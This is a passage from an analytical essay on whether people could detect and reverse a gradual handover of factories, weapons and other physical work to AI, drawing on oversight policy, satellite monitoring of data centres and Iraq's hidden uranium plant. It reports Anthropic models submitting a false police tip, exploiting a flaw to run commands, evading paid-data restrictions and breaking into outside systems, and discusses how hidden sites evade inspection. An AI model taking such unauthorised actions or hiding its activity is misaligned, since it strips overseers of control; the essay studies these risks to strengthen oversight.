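Driverless taxi companies have moved people out of the car and made each of them responsible for many cars. Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These are different companies, so the figures don't prove a trend. Nobody can watch 43 cars at once, so the assistants mostly wait for a car to request help. This is close to the monitoring Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it works only if the software detects when it needs help.

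Other checks have become formalities. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had already selected the requests to reject. Cigna disputed the report, but a doctor can hardly open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The program was far simpler than today's AI, so human review can become a formality long before machines outperform people.

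Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has operated a plant where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. People still plan production and repair the machines. The plant shows that a company can keep people out of routine production for decades while still relying on them for other work.

Laboratories have had more trouble with unchecked results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days of continuous work. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the software had misread many measurements and that the laboratory had found no new materials. The A-Lab's team defended the work. The robots had made the samples quickly, but human experts took several more weeks to question what the samples were.

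Governments can weaken a check without repealing it. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the US Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI policy, including bans on particular uses, if the law and government-wide rules allow it. The officer must document the reasons. The department also changed its test for when human oversight is mandatory, and now requires it for "high-impact" uses. Staff still may not rely solely on AI to arrest or search someone or to deny benefits.

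In these cases, companies and agencies have mostly kept people for exceptions, repairs and decisions with legal consequences, while removing them from routine work or giving them too little time to do it properly. This is not a general collapse of human oversight, and it is roughly what we would expect from the review example. But counting the people who formally approve decisions would overstate how much control they have.

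### Military pressure for autonomy

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and their main arguments don't apply to it. An army doesn't lose customers when its weapons make mistakes, and much of the harm from those mistakes falls on enemies or foreign civilians. A commander who waits for a careful review may lose soldiers in the meantime.

Air defence shows how competition can create pressure to reduce human checks. Suppose 200 drones approach at 100 kilometres an hour and the defenders detect them 10 kilometres away, six minutes before they arrive. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 36 in that time, so the defenders need six operators working without a pause. Alternatively, one person can approve all 200 shots in a single decision, by authorising the system to shoot at anything that looks like an attacking drone for the next six minutes.

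Physical delay offers little protection here, because armies already have many drones and may be able to make them more autonomous with new software or a small added computer. Drones, including those that people fly by remote control, cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). In November 2026, activists said drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in conflicts only in select instances, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

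Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous, since a drone that loses its radio link also loses its pilot. Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Usually, a person chooses the target and software guides the drone over the last stretch. But Ukraine and Russia also fly piloted drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt. Competition can therefore lead armies to improve the connection to a human pilot as well as to build weapons that work without it.

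American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes an expected shift from people starting actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

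On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, arguing that war is changing faster than the process that supports it (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). His plan uses exercises, and combat where possible, to decide which systems to expand. The command is still taking shape. Two months after the announcement, its planners issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

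The Pentagon has also put pressure on its reviewers. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth asked lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and he required officials who reject a request to sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo keeps the reviews and doesn't change the rules for using the weapons. But an official who has ten days to decide and must justify a refusal will probably find it easier to say yes.

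Some rules still require human checks. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September requires people to review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical or security-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For weapons, the department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department has never clearly defined that phrase. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. In June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its weapons policy.

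A Senate committee tried to make the phrase more precise that month in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene or shut them down, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would do much of the checking, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

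The draft resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's list of less demanding checks, so legislators evidently think such checks can work for weapons too. But an off switch is useful only if the operator has time to notice a mistake. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews acting on their system's faulty warnings shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews could have held their fire, but they had very little time to decide.

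International rules have weakened in at least one respect. At UN talks in Geneva in early September, the United States and Russia got negotiators to delete a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which cites The Washington Post. They also got a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely removed. On 21 November the wider conference extended the talks to 2028 without agreeing to binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty.

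### What the United States and China have said about human control

In the clearest commitment between the two countries, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

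The next statements were broader and weaker. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump had said before the meeting that he did not intend to negotiate limits. Both governments announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. But Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

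The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*.

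Neither version appeared in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency did report that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but that was a general remark about AI risks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not agreed which operations count as major.

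An unwritten agreement can still be useful if both sides want it. Neither government gains from a war that a machine starts by accident, and that shared interest may restrain them more than the agreement's wording. But Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The narrower version of the agreement wouldn't prevent that. It would allow a general to approve an offensive in the morning and let software choose a thousand targets by the evening, because a human would still have been involved in launching the offensive.

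## Would people notice the change, and could they then stop it?

Even a slow handover protects people only if they notice it and can still reverse it. They should notice it easily if it requires large new buildings. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, a site larger than 450 soccer fields, a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Neighbours, power companies and local officials know about such a project long before it opens.

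### What satellites and permits reveal

An AI data centre's heat is hard to hide. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands beside the buildings or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers search satellite images for this equipment along with backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings from a matching Amazon site in Indiana.

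The researchers count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much power a site uses. They can check the answer against permits, because American developers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures for each building's power use ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. It thinks about 80% of its estimates of computing equipment's power use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

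On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The database may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of chips, and it has less information on places that don't put permits online. Some buildings also have no obvious outdoor cooling, including Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

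Satellites are little use for finding small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the detection limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An image classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A data centre with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container.

Deliberate hiding also makes larger sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a government might be able to power such a site in secret. It would have more trouble keeping the people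 involved quiet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment sellers, any of whom could talk to an inspector.

Robot factories may be harder to pick out than data centres because they don't need rows of giant fans. They also take up little land. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of floor space, while Epoch AI measured Meta's Hyperion data-centre site in Louisiana at 11 square kilometres. Some robot makers could also move into old car plants, where a satellite image would show nothing new.

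### Iraq's hidden uranium plant

In the 1980s Iraq built a large nuclear weapons programme that trained inspectors missed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile Iraq was building a plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with calutrons. These are huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

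Calutrons use a great deal of electricity, but Iraq powered its Tarmiya plant through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. It also left out the security fence that analysts expect around a weapons site. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces bombed Tarmiya without knowing what it was for. Inspectors worked out its purpose only after the war, with help from a defector. In June 1991 they photographed calutron parts on lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

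Foreign governments knew that the buildings existed but were not looking for a technology that everyone else had given up. An AI system that designed an unfamiliar kind of factory might benefit from the same mistake.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more encouraging about the wider record. The IAEA's safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, especially before the 1990s, but in each of those cases somebody discovered the programme or its government abandoned it before it had produced a weapon. Commercial satellites have since made secret construction harder. Still, Iraq's programme was exposed only because Iraq lost a war, and inspectors can't rely on that happening in other cases.

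### Who is running the machines?

Iraq had to build something, but an owner who puts software in charge of existing equipment, as Google did with its data-centre cooling, changes nothing that a satellite can photograph. A photograph of the car park at shift change can suggest that a plant has few workers, but it can't show whether they take their orders from a manager or an AI. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using the chips even at the sites it tracks closely, because the rental contracts are secret.

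To find out who controls a plant, an inspector would have to go inside, read the logs, check who can change the settings, and ask the staff to run the plant for a day without the software.

Logs help only if somebody reads the right ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's AI models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The models submitted forms they shouldn't have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effect on the world.

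In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip described a sighting of someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no such description. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. The model's instructions didn't forbid it to submit forms.

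Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A more serious incident took longer to find. Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills, because a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff came across them only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic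 then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

These delays only partly indicate what would happen in a factory. Nobody at Anthropic had a reason to look for the police tip, because it had done no visible harm. But if a robot arm started dropping car doors, a supervisor would be there within minutes. Factories also count their materials, so someone would eventually ask about missing steel.

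But much of the work of running a factory is done by entering information into a computer. An AI system that ordered extra motors, postponed an inspection or gave itself access to another machine would be doing something much like filling in a web form, and the effects might take months to appear. A factory owner may also have worse records than Anthropic, which had transcripts of its models' work and the staff to search them. The Philadelphia case is therefore better evidence about unauthorised decisions than about machines that visibly misbehave.

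### How much warning would people get?

Suppose AI does 1% of the world's physical work and its share doubles every year. After three years the share is 8%, and people still do nearly all the work. It reaches 32% after five years and passes half before the end of the sixth.

Growth usually slows as a technology runs out of easy uses. A common way to model this is to assume that the ratio of AI's work to people's work doubles each year, rather than AI's share of the total. The share is then 7.5% after three years and 24% after five, and it passes half during the seventh year. The slowdown delays that point by about a year, but it comes too late to help people who are still deciding when AI's share is 8%.

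It is harder to judge whether the doubling would continue. In their Asterisk conversation, Cotra and Lee discussed a scenario in which production of robots as capable as human bodies doubled every year. Cotra asked whether people should extend the trend to the number that self-sufficient AI would need. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes very predictable once such growth is under way, but he thought the cost of repairs could still stop the growth. A government that saw a share of 2% or 4% would have to consider both possibilities, since many technologies have doubled a few times and then stalled.

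Poor data would delay the decision further. If a quantity doubles every year, an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 is off by about six months. Epoch AI's confidence range for the share of AI computing its data covers is 30% to 79%, which is equivalent to almost a year and a half of such growth.

Laws also take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. If a government began drafting a law when AI did 8% of the work and needed three years to put it in place, AI would by then do 64% of the work, or 39% with the slowdown.

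In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity use grew from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021. Late that year the energy regulator tightened the rules for new connections, and the grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. The share still rose to 22% by 2024, because companies kept filling sites that already had contracts for power.

Ireland's decision to act at 14% seems reasonable, because it had solid figures and a blackout would have hurt everyone. For AI in physical work, the benefits at 14% would be obvious while the loss of control would still be a forecast, so a reasonable government might well wait longer. It could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance what it would do at 5% or 10%, while the decision requires little sacrifice and few companies have a stake in it.

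### The price of switching off

If AI did 8% of an economy's work and people couldn't take over that work, switching it off would cut output by roughly as much as the American economy lost in the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments accepted that loss for a few months. If AI did 64% of the work, switching it off would leave people without most of the goods they normally get and probably short of food.

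Shutting down a system can do too much harm for people to keep it off for long. In May 2021, criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid the attackers about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days.

The aluminium maker Norsk Hydro did better after a similar attack in 2019. It refused to pay, and staff ran many of its plants by hand while technicians rebuilt the computer systems. They could do that because enough of them still knew how. A company that had relied on AI for ten years might have the same machines and still be able to switch the AI off, but have no staff who knew how to run the machines without it.

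The people who gain from a technology will also defend it. Data centres pay for a large part of the budget of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than almost anywhere else. In March 2025 the county ended automatic approval of new data centres in the areas that had allowed it. It didn't close existing ones, and doing so would have meant cutting schools and other services or raising residents' taxes. The owners and suppliers of robot factories, and the towns that host them, would have similar reasons to keep them open.

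If one country restricts data centres, developers may just build them in another. Singapore paused the construction of new data centres from 2019 until 2022 because of the land and electricity they used. Developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. Rivalry between governments makes joint limits harder to agree, but it doesn't always prevent them. Scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, and governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible in September 1987. It helped that a few companies made most of those chemicals and that substitutes were expected.

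Carbon dioxide is a discouraging example of people noticing a change and failing to stop it. Scientists have measured its rise continuously since 1958, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels have still grown by more than 60% since 1992, because too many people depend on the fuels.

On the supply side, AI resembles the ozone case. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could therefore halt the production of new AI chips, and could reliably shut down a data centre they supervise by cutting its power. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and the question of what governments would do after catching a violator. They also expect the task to become harder as better software lets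 smaller, less visible sites do dangerous work. The demand side looks more like fossil fuels, since nearly everyone has a reason to keep a machine that does useful work cheaply.

### Fast responses to visible harm

Sudden accidents have led to much quicker action. California, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of one. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the 2010 Flash Crash to argue that regulators can respond when AI enters a new area where mistakes have serious consequences.

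On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, taking the Dow Jones index about 9% below its previous close. An automatic rule on a Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. Five weeks later regulators approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five minutes. Regulators did not finish their full account of the crash until the end of September, so they had limited the danger before they fully understood it.

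This is good evidence that people can control very fast machines, but the conditions were favourable. The exchange already had a stop rule, it kept a record of every trade, and a five-second pause cost almost nothing. Something had also plainly gone wrong on a particular afternoon, whereas a gradual handover of factories to AI might never have such a clear moment of failure.

An early accident could still help. If a badly supervised AI wrecked a chemical plant while AI did only 4% of physical work, governments might introduce stop rules and inspections that would also slow a more dangerous handover later. Governments would be more likely to act if the machines failed often. If the machines were very reliable, people would get fewer warnings and have more reason to depend on them.

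### Signs worth measuring

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy. Several measurements would help reduce uncertainty about physical control, and some already exist.

| What to measure | Latest figure | What would be worrying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids shipped for factory and warehouse work | About 4,000 in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count | Doubling every year while the robots also need fewer repairs |
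| Machinery's share of American output | About 1% | A steady rise towards the 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy |
| AI computing capacity missing from Epoch AI's database | 54%, with a range of 21% to 70% | A rising share, or large numbers of chips with no known owner |
| Time taken to discover an unauthorised AI action | 72 days for the police tip, about seven months for the January break-in | Delays that stay this long as AI gets access to more machinery |
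| How long essential plants can run with their AI switched off | No public figure | Plants that can't keep running, or owners who refuse to test them |

Another number worth tracking is how many people AI still needs for upkeep, though nobody has good data on it. Official statistics also arrive late. The latest detailed input-output tables describe 2017, and a share of 1% that doubled every year would pass half in under six years, less time than has passed since then. Monthly figures on orders for robots, machine tools and transformers would be rougher but far more useful as a warning.

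Switching the AI off for a day is the most direct test of whether people are still in control. Any owner or regulator could start these tests now, while the stakes are low, much as power companies and hospitals already rehearse for blackouts. A plant that fails can retrain its staff or restore its manual controls, as long as people who remember how to run it still work there.
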